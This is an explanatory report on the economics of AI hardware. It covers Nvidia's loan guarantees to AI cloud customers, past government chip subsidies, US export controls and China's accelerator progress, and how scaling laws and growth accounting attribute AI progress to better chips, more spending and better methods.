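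### When the seller helps the buyer borrow

Nvidia also helps customers raise the money to buy its chips. It invests in AI cloud companies, which rent out accelerators, and promises to cover some of their obligations if they cannot pay. *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) describes a tally by the news site The Information, according to which Nvidia had made up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments by July 2026 and directly invested more than $7 billion. These commitments include promises to pay landlords if tenants default and to rent computing capacity from the cloud companies.

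Nvidia's largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion, supports the construction of an OpenAI data-centre campus in Ohio. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The guarantee takes effect only when arrangements for financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. In October, Nvidia's guarantees were capped at $118 billion in total, and it had not yet paid out anything, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

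High margins make this kind of support attractive to Nvidia. Suppose it sells a start-up $10 billion of chips that cost $2.5 billion to make, and guarantees an $8 billion loan for the purchase. If the start-up fails and the lender recovers $3 billion by selling the chips, Nvidia pays the remaining $5 billion and still makes a profit of $2.5 billion. A supplier with a gross margin of 30 per cent would lose $2 billion on the same deal. The OpenAI guarantee is riskier than this example because it covers construction as well as chips.

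Critics call such arrangements circular because some of the money Nvidia puts at risk comes back to it as sales. The business professor Kathryn Harrigan points out in Estrada's *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) that the arrangements make it harder to tell how many chips customers would buy without help. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, reportedly questioned in the spring how the company chose which borrowers to support and how it valued the guarantees. In November, Kress promised to be "disciplined and selective".

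The SEC, the American financial regulator, is also examining Nvidia's accounting. The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. It is not known whether the inquiry covers the guarantees. Nvidia had already changed how it reports sales by country, which removed Singapore from the list despite the company's large business there. Its accounts are therefore a better guide to how much it sells than to where the chips go.

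Hyperscalers are also borrowing more. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026). The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that the links it creates could spread trouble from one part of the financial system to another.

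### Whether the boom can pay for itself

The boom would be self-sustaining if sales of AI products covered the cost of the hardware, including replacements and expansion. The best evidence for this is how quickly those sales are growing. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion of annual revenue by July 2026, while expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Hyperscalers also account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and they can draw on large profits from other businesses. The guarantees matter much less for those sales than for sales to start-ups and small cloud companies.

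Hardware spending is still far ahead of AI revenue. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the latest quarter were equivalent to $430 billion a year. Assuming the hardware lasts five years, one year's purchases cost $86 billion a year, before buildings, electricity and staff. If customers kept buying at the same rate for five years, the yearly cost would reach $430 billion. Other companies also earn money from these chips, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue shows how much more the industry will have to earn.

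Lenders have already become warier of the weakest buyers. In October 2026, yields on bonds issued by the AI cloud company CoreWeave rose above 15 per cent, which means investors saw a serious risk of not being repaid. Dina (2026) reported in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* that by late November, Nvidia's shares had also suffered their longest run of weekly losses since 2008. This fall is weaker evidence about demand for AI, because Huang's temporary departure as chief executive and the SEC inquiry also worried investors.

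On these figures, AI revenue does not yet cover the spending on hardware, though it is growing fast enough that it might. Until it does, the supply of new hardware depends partly on hyperscalers' other profits and on the willingness of investors and lenders to keep funding it. TSMC is much more exposed to a loss of their confidence than it was when phone chips paid for its new nodes. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21 per cent.

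## Government interventions: what changes when firms' incentives change

Governments have often changed what chip companies could earn, by buying their products, giving them subsidies or cutting them off from customers and suppliers. These interventions give only rough evidence of how companies respond to incentives, because governments tend to step in when an industry is already changing. American military orders gave companies a reason to make integrated circuits before most other customers could afford them. Later subsidies seem to have worked best where companies could also get foreign technology. American export controls have left Chinese AI chips much further behind Nvidia's, but have also helped give Chinese chip makers a home market with little foreign competition.

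### Who bought the first chips

In 1962 an integrated circuit cost about $50, and the American military and space programmes bought every one that American companies made. They wanted light, reliable electronics for missiles and spacecraft and would pay a high price for them. The economist John Tilton's figures show how quickly other customers followed:

| Year | Average price | Total sales ($ million) | Government share | Sales to other customers ($ million) |
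|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 41 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 79 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | $5.05 | 148 | 53% | 70 |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 312 | 37% | 197 |

Bown and Wang, who also cite Tilton, put the government's share at only about half in the early 1960s. Their figure probably covers all semiconductors, including separate transistors.

Engineers at two companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, developed the integrated circuit themselves in 1958 and 1959. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for a different way to connect large numbers of transistors at the time, but the silicon integrated circuit proved better. The government contributed mainly by buying the circuits while they were still too expensive for most civilian products. On Tilton's figures, the price fell by roughly a quarter each time cumulative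 output doubled, so military orders paid for much of the manufacturing experience that made chips affordable to everyone else. The military also made its contractors share technology, which helped new competitors enter the market.

Commercial demand then overtook government demand within a few years. Government purchases rose from $4 million in 1962 to about $115 million in 1968, but sales to other customers rose much faster. When Moore published his forecast in 1965, the government still bought almost three-quarters of the industry's output, and he was trying to win over commercial customers.

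It is unclear how long those customers would have taken to arrive without the military. Japan's chip makers grew by supplying calculators and other consumer goods, which shows that civilian demand could sustain an industry. But they started with American technology, and military orders had helped fund its early development.

### SEMATECH and the companies' own research

Fourteen American chip makers founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987 to respond to Japanese competition in memory chips. The Department of Defense contributed $100 million a year, which the members matched. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, other companies had to wait six to nine months longer than members to buy equipment that SEMATECH had funded.

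The usual argument for subsidising research is that no company will pay alone for work that mainly benefits its rivals. ASML's customers later overcame this problem by sharing the cost.

In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested whether SEMATECH had solved this problem. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, membership obliges companies to pay for research that others can use, so members' total research spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop paying separately for the same work, so spending should fall. They compared members with other American semiconductor companies and found that SEMATECH had led members to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year.

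Irwin and Klenow took this as support for the sharing hypothesis. If ten companies each spend $20 million on the same problem and a joint laboratory can solve it for $50 million, the companies together save $150 million and learn just as much. But those savings give them good reason to pay for the laboratory themselves, so this reading weakens the case for a subsidy.

Public money may instead have replaced private money, or companies may have dropped useful projects. Either would look the same in their accounts. The study also measured research as a share of sales. A company that spends $100 million on research and has sales of $1 billion has a ratio of 10 per cent. If better equipment raises its sales to $1.2 billion, the ratio falls to 8.3 per cent even though its research spending hasn't changed. American chip makers' sales did recover in the early 1990s, so SEMATECH's success could have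 contributed to the apparent cut in research.

The effect may also be partly due to chance, since the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) describes it as small and only marginally significant. Members were mostly large companies that might have changed their spending anyway, and non-members also benefited from better equipment once they could buy it. Members kept paying for SEMATECH after the federal subsidy ended in the mid-1990s, which is simpler evidence that sharing was worthwhile.

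### How large are today's subsidies?

Every major chip-making region now subsidises its industry, but the amounts are hard to establish. Goldberg and colleagues searched a database of trade policies and found 58 that supported chip companies in seventeen countries between 2010 and 2022. They estimate that China committed about $42 for every $1,000 of its average yearly GDP, compared with $51 in South Korea. They conclude that China's support is not unusual for the size of its economy, although it totals roughly $500 billion, against less than $80 billion for South Korea.

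Both totals are uncertain. One package that South Korea announced in 2021 makes up more than 90 per cent of the Korean figure, and governments do not always spend what they announce. Most of the Chinese figure comes from a market-research firm's estimates of provincial spending, and Goldberg and colleagues do not know how the firm made them. They also found no support in Taiwan, probably because they counted only new policies. The OECD, working mainly from company accounts, had identified Taiwan as a major supporter of its chip companies.

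Goldberg and colleagues therefore also estimated subsidies indirectly, using a survey of what fabless companies paid foundries for wafers from 2004 to 2019. They used a model of competition to infer each country's production costs from its prices. They adjusted for wages, chip features, the type of process, the date and the foundry's experience, and treated any remaining difference between countries as a subsidy. By this measure, costs were lower than in Taiwan by 6.8 per cent in Japan, 6.6 per cent in South Korea, 6.3 per cent in China and 4.3 per cent in the United States.

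China again looks typical, but the difference the model leaves unexplained could include anything it omits, such as cheap land. TSMC's customers may pay extra for reliability that the survey does not record, which would appear in the model as higher costs in Taiwan. The data end in 2019, before the largest recent programmes began.

### Learning from other countries' factories

The same model estimates how foundries learn. In it, a foundry's experience with a process is approximately

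own output with that process + 0.18 × own output with other processes + 0.14 × other countries' output with that process.

Cost is proportional to experience to the power of −0.36, so doubling experience cuts cost by about 22 per cent (1 − 2<sup>−0.36</sup>). Goldberg and colleagues estimated a cut of 4.5 per cent when they counted only a foundry's own output with the same process. The estimate rose to 12.4 per cent when they added the foundry's other processes, and to 22.3 per cent when they also added other countries' output.

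The estimates differ so much because latecomers set their prices differently. Taiwanese and Japanese foundries introduced new processes at high prices that fell quickly. Chinese foundries arrived later with low prices that fell slowly. This looks like weak learning, unless the Chinese foundries had already benefited from experience elsewhere. Subsidies for a new process could produce the same pattern, but latecomers in several other countries also started with low prices.

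Suppose the leading foundry has made a million wafers when a newcomer starts. The newcomer begins with the equivalent of 140,000 wafers of experience, and its costs are about twice the leader's. Once the newcomer has made 200,000 wafers of its own, its costs fall to about 1.5 times the leader's, if the leader makes no more in the meantime.

Goldberg and colleagues suggest that customers and suppliers carry much of this knowledge across borders. A chip designer that has solved a problem with one foundry can take the solution to another, and ASML can use what it learns at TSMC to improve the machines it sells to Samsung. The data cannot show how much knowledge spreads this way rather than through technology licences or engineers who change jobs.

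Learning also gives foundries a commercial reason to keep prices low. A foundry that sells more wafers now will have lower costs later, so giving up some early profit can be worthwhile. In the model, typical Taiwanese prices would have been about 9 per cent higher if foundries had ignored this benefit. This is the largest effect for any country in the study, which fits with TSMC most often having to learn a new process first.

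### What this means for the CHIPS Act and Chinese support

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion to support American chip manufacturing. If learning is as strong as Goldberg and colleagues estimate, a subsidised fab makes more chips now and lowers the cost of later ones, and some of the benefit goes to other countries. But $39 billion is less than TSMC's capital expenditure budget for 2026 alone. TSMC also runs its Arizona fabs itself, so it will keep much of what it learns there. The Act therefore seems better suited to moving production to the United States than to making chips improve faster, as Miao's simulations also imply.

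The Act's effect is hard to isolate. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, two years before Congress passed the law. The AI boom then began within months and gave chip makers a much stronger reason to build.

China's experience suggests that money is not enough without access to technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Taiwan's government ran a pilot plant with the American company RCA, then passed what it had learned to companies including UMC and TSMC. South Korea's three large chip makers formed 22 technology alliances with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985.

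China used similar policies for decades but repeatedly failed to attract the partners it wanted, and its companies remained behind the frontier. Limited access may not fully explain this. China's own demand for finished electronics was also fairly low until the 2010s, so it had little to offer foreign companies in return for their technology.

### What the export rules say in late 2026

The United States now restricts China's access to several stages of AI chip production:

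| What a Chinese company might want | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | Dutch export restrictions prevent sales, and ASML has never shipped one to China |
| Advanced chips from TSMC or another foreign foundry | American rules bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad |
| High-bandwidth memory | Restricted since December 2024 when sold separately |
| Nvidia's H200 accelerator | Case-by-case licences since January 2026, but Nvidia has stopped shipments |
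| Accelerators rented abroad | Licence needed for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power |

The main controls on accelerators date from October 2022, when the United States banned the sale to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100. Chinese companies could still legally rent such chips in other countries. The Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap (BIS, 2026).

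The new rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and sets a threshold of 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, a tiny fraction of a modern AI data centre.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. Foundries will find it harder to accept advanced designs from companies the US government has not approved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule could still change, because the public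 can comment until January 2027.

China has restricted imports as well. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the waiting chips have roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

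In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 defence of the export controls, McGuire argued that China had refused weaker Nvidia chips to bargain for better ones. But Beijing kept out most of the more powerful H200s even after Washington approved them. It now seems more likely that China wants to protect its own chip makers, so American rules are only partly responsible for the lack of foreign competition in China.

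### Chinese chips before and after the controls

SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, has fallen further behind TSMC:

| SMIC process | First production | Similar TSMC process | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 2019 | 16 nm, 2015 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2021 | 7 nm, 2018 | 3 years |
| N+3, a denser 7 nm | 2025 | 7 nm with EUV, 2019 | 6 years |

N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

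The years before 2022 are a poor baseline, because SMIC already lacked EUV machines and the United States had begun restricting its other equipment in 2020. GlobalFoundries and UMC, which faced no such restrictions, are a useful comparison. Both could buy EUV machines but gave up before reaching 7 nm because they did not expect it to be profitable. SMIC went further without EUV, which suggests that government support and guaranteed customers gave it a reason to continue that ordinary commercial foundries lacked.

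The controls have had little visible effect on SMIC's total capacity. SMIC reports that this rose from the equivalent of about 450,000 8-inch wafers a month at the end of 2018 to 714,000 at the end of 2022, an increase of 58 per cent in four years. It had reached 1.12 million by September 2026 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*), a further increase of 57 per cent in slightly under four years.

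Most of this capacity is for older kinds of chip, which the controls largely do not restrict. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 larger, 12-inch wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. That is about 12 per cent of its total capacity by area. Chinese companies also bought a lot of equipment before the rules tightened, so recent growth may overstate how fast they can expand in future.

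The change in accelerators is much larger. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second:

| | 2019, 16-bit | 2026, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 256 (Ascend 910) | 1,000 (Ascend 950DT) |
| Nvidia | 125 (V100) | 4,500 (B300) |
| Huawei's speed as a share of Nvidia's | 205% | 22% |

In 2019 Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910, was faster on paper than Nvidia's best, the V100, though the V100 was already two years old and Nvidia's A100 overtook the Ascend 910 a year later. TSMC made the Ascend 910 until American rules ended that arrangement in 2020. Most of Huawei's decline is therefore probably due to losing TSMC rather than to worse design.

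Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's are slower, they will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

This small share is weaker evidence of the controls' effect than the gap in speed is. AMD has full access to TSMC and makes chips about as fast as Nvidia's, yet it shipped only about 8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in late 2025. Without the controls, Huawei might still have been a small competitor, but its chips would probably have been much faster.

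Even Huawei's current output depends partly on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of its 2026 accelerators will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI thinks its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. According to McGuire, TSMC also made nearly three million accelerator dies (pieces of silicon) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the rules.

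### Lost machines and a protected market

Without EUV, SMIC must use multiple patterning. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to produce, compared with around three months for a similar chip at TSMC.

Defects probably also explain why Huawei made its chips smaller. The Ascend 910C has two pieces of silicon of about 6.7 square centimetres each, while those in the 950 are about 4 square centimetres. With one defect for every four square centimetres, about 19 per cent of the larger pieces would work, compared with 37 per cent of the smaller ones. Huawei gets more working chips from each wafer, but each piece has less room for circuits.

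Chinese chip makers have gained customers who would once have chosen Nvidia. By McGuire's account, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Huawei expects to sell about $12 billion of AI chips in 2026, and that revenue can fund research and new production. Investors seem to expect more sales. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that shares in Chinese suppliers surged in late November as the rules tightened.

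Huawei has also brought forward its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). Ma and Tao both write for the state-run Global Times, which has reason to emphasise Chinese progress.

The learning formula gives a rough idea of how much extra demand would make up for isolation. Suppose SMIC has made 500,000 wafers with a process and the rest of the world has made 10 million. With normal spillovers, SMIC would have the equivalent of 1.9 million wafers of experience. Without spillovers, its costs would be about 60 per cent higher, and it would have to make nearly four times as many wafers itself to catch up. The real loss is smaller, because the controls don't erase what SMIC has already learned or stop engineers from changing jobs.

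Even a very large home market won't enable SMIC to print the finest patterns cheaply without the right machines. So far, losing access to foreign technology has affected Huawei's best chips more than the protected market has, while the protected market has mainly helped Chinese companies make more of the less advanced chips. An analyst Tao quotes also names advanced lithography machines as the remaining bottleneck, a notable admission in a state-run paper.

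The balance could shift if China develops its own EUV machines, which Epoch AI does not expect before 2030. Steady orders from companies that cannot buy foreign equipment give Chinese suppliers more reason to do that work. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found the controls had already benefited Chinese companies. Those companies can benefit even as the gap in accelerators widens, because a supplier can win more orders while its products remain well behind the best foreign ones.

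The export controls do not seem to have slowed Nvidia, because demand outside China has exceeded supply. In theory, losing a large market reduces the reward for developing better chips, and the loss of Chinese sales would matter more in a slump.

### Why Chinese AI models are closer than Chinese chips

Leading Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by months, while Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. The small gap between models doesn't mean the hardware gap is small, because much of the computing power behind the Chinese models came from Nvidia chips. Chinese developers bought these chips before the controls, bought weaker versions afterwards and rented others abroad. Some also obtained smuggled chips.

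A developer can also devote a larger share of its chips to training. Suppose an American company has a million accelerators and uses 10 per cent of them for its largest training run, while a Chinese company has 100,000 and uses 60 per cent. The American company has ten times as many chips, but its training run is only 1.7 times as large. The training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so a 1.7-fold gap equals about four months of growth, while a tenfold gap equals about 17 months. This allocation leaves the Chinese company with far fewer chips for experiments and customers.

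Developers that are behind can learn from the leaders' published research or train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Both methods reduce the computing power needed to catch up, but they work less well for taking the lead. A short lag between two countries' models is therefore weak evidence of how many chips each country has or how good those chips are.

Models trained on Chinese chips are a better test of Chinese hardware, and there are now several. 정 (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, reports that the delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. China Telecom used 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to train a model with 285 billion adjustable values. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek measured the 910C at 60 per cent of an H100's performance, which would make China Telecom's chips equivalent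 to about 4,900 H100s.

Chinese chips can therefore train large models, but supply is still tight. Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, said a shortage of computing power was the biggest constraint on developing its M4 model, which he scored 50 out of 100. The November rule on renting chips abroad will make this shortage worse if the United States enforces it well, but it is too recent to have affected the models now on sale.

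## Experiments, accounting and surveys: how much hardware has driven AI

Larger training runs produce better AI models, and controlled experiments show that the extra computing power is one cause of the improvement. Cheaper chips account for only about a fifth to a quarter of the recent growth in computing power. Developers got the rest mainly by buying more chips and running them for longer. But they might not have spent so much if each dollar had bought less, so hardware probably contributed more than its share of the growth suggests. AI researchers surveyed on the question put its contribution much higher.

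### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data and the training compute. Researchers find one by training many models that differ only in these inputs, then fitting a curve to the results. They usually measure performance by the loss, which for a language model shows how badly it predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives the correct piece a probability of *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, averaged over many examples. A model that always gives the correct piece a 10 per cent chance has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it 20 per cent has a loss of 1.6.

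Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a well-known early version in 2020. They found that loss was proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times as much compute lowered it by about 11 per cent. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and arrived at a fuller equation:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 411 ÷ *D*<sup>0.28</sup>.

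*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of pieces of text it trains on. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. The table shows what the equation predicts if the developer makes the best choice each time.

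| Training compute (calculations) | Predicted loss | Loss above the 1.69 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.03 | 0.34 |
| 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.93 | 0.24 |
| 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.86 | 0.17 |
| 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.81 | 0.12 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss, so the gains continue but get smaller. The lower rows extend the curve far beyond the models that DeepMind fitted it to. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found errors in the fitted numbers. In their corrected version, each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss.

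These experiments are the best evidence that compute improves models, because the researchers chose how much compute each model received, whereas historically compute, data, methods and the number of researchers all grew together.

The DeepMind experiments also showed that a model's performance depends on how developers use compute, not only on how much they use. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues instead trained a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's previous one on more than four times as much text. The smaller model used about the same compute and performed better.

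### From lower loss to more capable models

A small fall in loss can correspond to a large gain in ability, so later research has tried to link compute to test scores directly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2024 which found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as training compute grows. Ten times as much compute greatly raises the score of a model that gets half the questions right, but can add very little to the score of one that already gets 95 per cent right, even if its abilities are still improving at the same rate.

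Compute also helps after training. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that OpenAI found a similar relationship between how long a model deliberates before answering and how well it performs. Better chips can therefore improve a model both by allowing a larger training run and by making long deliberation affordable.

Developers now devote more of their training to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how the results change with computing power. Scores again followed an S-shaped curve, but some training methods levelled off at higher scores than others, so a developer could not fully make up for an inferior method by using more chips.

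Scaling laws don't include price, so they predict the same performance from a given amount of compute whether it came from better chips or a bigger budget. Economists use growth accounting, which splits a total into the factors that multiply to produce it, to find out how much of the growth in compute came from better chips.

### Splitting up the growth in training compute

The simplest split is

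training compute = dollars spent × calculations per dollar.

If the cost of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, as Zheng and colleagues found, each dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing as it did the year before. For training compute to grow fourfold in a year, spending must then grow 2.8-fold (4 ÷ 1.43).

Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be measured on a logarithmic scale. It takes about four gains of 1.43, multiplied together, to make a fourfold increase, so hardware's share is about a quarter, or more exactly ln 1.43 ÷ ln 4, which is 26 per cent. Korinek's figures give almost the same answer. He starts from a 16-fold rise in training compute over two years and attributes a factor of two to Moore's law, leaving a factor of eight for spending. Hardware's share is then ln 2 ÷ ln 16, or 25 per cent.

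Both inputs need updating. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year rather than fourfold, and Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Estimates of price-performance also vary, mainly because they cover different chips, periods and number formats. The table gives hardware's share for each combination of the two inputs.

| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 6× a year |
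|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 16% | 15% |
| 43% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| 49% | 29% | 25% | 22% |
| 69% | 38% | 33% | 29% |

The last row measures each chip at its shortest number format, which is relevant only if developers switched to shorter numbers as quickly as the chips allowed. The most reasonable central estimate is a fifth to a quarter.

The same arithmetic works for a single company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If each dollar buys 1.43 times as much compute as it did the year before, Anthropic's computing power grows 5.7-fold a year, and hardware again accounts for about a fifth of the growth.

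The share is larger for the industry as a whole. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and a 1.43-fold gain accounts for 39 per cent of that growth. Leading developers have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger proportion of its chips.

That can't continue indefinitely. If a developer owned 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its stock grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own 80 per cent after three years. Epoch AI expects that once the top developers hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. Hardware improvements would then make up more of any remaining growth.

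### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Splitting compute into dollars and calculations per dollar hides the effect of longer training runs. A developer that keeps the same chips busy for twice as long doubles its training compute without buying more hardware. Epoch AI has measured this effect separately, using models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. The last column converts its figures into each factor's share of the combined growth.

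| Factor | Yearly growth | Range (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6, while Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the same group of models grew about 4.2-fold a year. The two differ because developers do not publish every figure for every model, so each estimate comes from a slightly different set of models. Epoch AI left out changes in how efficiently developers use their chips, because the data were poor and the effect seemed small.

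Chip speed and price-performance give similar shares here, but they measure different things. If a new accelerator is twice as fast and costs twice as much, chip speed has doubled and price-performance has not changed. The prices of Nvidia's fastest chips have risen considerably, so a breakdown by chip speed attributes to hardware some of the growth that came from higher spending.

The length of training runs is the factor most likely to stop growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs, but considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. A developer that starts later can use better chips and newer methods, so a very long run may be out of date before it finishes. If run length started at 100 days and grew 1.4-fold annually, it would exceed a year in about four years. If runs then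 stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers bought chips even faster.

### Why a share of the growth is not a cause

Developers buy more computing power partly because it is cheap, but growth accounting treats spending as if it would have risen at the same rate whatever chips cost. Suppose that whenever a calculation becomes 1 per cent cheaper, developers buy about 3 per cent more calculations. If the price falls by 30 per cent in a year, the same money buys 1.43 times as many calculations. Developers then buy 1.43<sup>3</sup>, or 2.9, times as many and double their spending. The accounting would attribute a third of this growth to hardware and two-thirds to spending, although none of it would have happened if chips had not improved.

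Spending also influences hardware. For example, Nvidia gave up most of the 64-bit circuits on its B300 chip in return for faster 4-bit arithmetic because of demand from AI companies. Some of what the accounting attributes to better chips therefore happened because customers were spending so much.

Cheap chips were probably necessary for the boom in AI spending, but there is a good argument that they don't explain all of it. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law until about 2010, and much faster afterwards. Computing had been getting cheaper for decades by then without setting off a rush to buy more of it for AI. Spending took off only once neural networks had begun to produce useful results.

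*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) takes a longer view. It fits an equation of a kind that economists use for whole industries to five decades of AI research:

research output = constant × compute<sup>0.2</sup> × researchers<sup>0.8</sup>.

The exponent of 0.2 on compute comes from the paper, and the 0.8 on researchers follows from the usual assumption that the two add up to one. Doubling compute then raises output by only 15 per cent, but the 25 doublings that Moore's law produces in fifty years raise it 32-fold. The number of researchers would have had to grow about 76-fold to have the same effect. The paper presents its result as support for the idea that Moore's law has been the main driver of AI progress.

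That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because nobody has a good estimate of how much of the world's computing power went to AI research, which the paper calls an important open question. Compute and the research workforce also grew together for most of the period, so their effects are as hard to separate as those of time and production experience in the test of Wright's law. The paper's point about the future is more secure. AI's share of all computing cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a rising share can make up for a slower Moore's law only for a while.

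### How much came from better methods

Developers also learn to get the same result from fewer calculations, through better model designs, training data and training methods. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Korinek cites an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that this efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year. Together with fourfold yearly growth in compute, this gives a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. On a log scale, by Korinek's figures, better chips account for 15 per cent of that rise, more spending for 45 per cent and better methods for 40 per cent.

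Gundlach and colleagues measured something slightly different, the price of running a finished model rather than of training one. They combined test scores with the prices that companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimated

log(price of taking the test) = *a* + *b* × (test score, rescaled) + *c* × time.

The coefficient *c* measures how quickly the price of a given score falls. For the models that offered the best value at the time, that price fell about fivefold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and almost twelvefold a year on problems modelled on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

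Prices can fall because of thinner profit margins as well as technical progress. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so companies selling access to them cannot charge much above cost. The researchers attributed the slower price decline of these models to technical progress and the rest of the overall decline to competition. They then divided the technical progress figure by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware and counted what remained as algorithmic progress.

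| Test | Total yearly fall in price | Competition | Hardware | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 3.2× |
| AIME-style problems | 11.7× | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.3× |

The two estimates for better methods agree closely, but each is very uncertain. The 90 per cent confidence interval for GPQA-Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The result also depends on including only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, prices on GPQA-Diamond fell more slowly than hardware costs, which would leave none of the fall to attribute to better methods. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed, rather than a cheap score on these tests.

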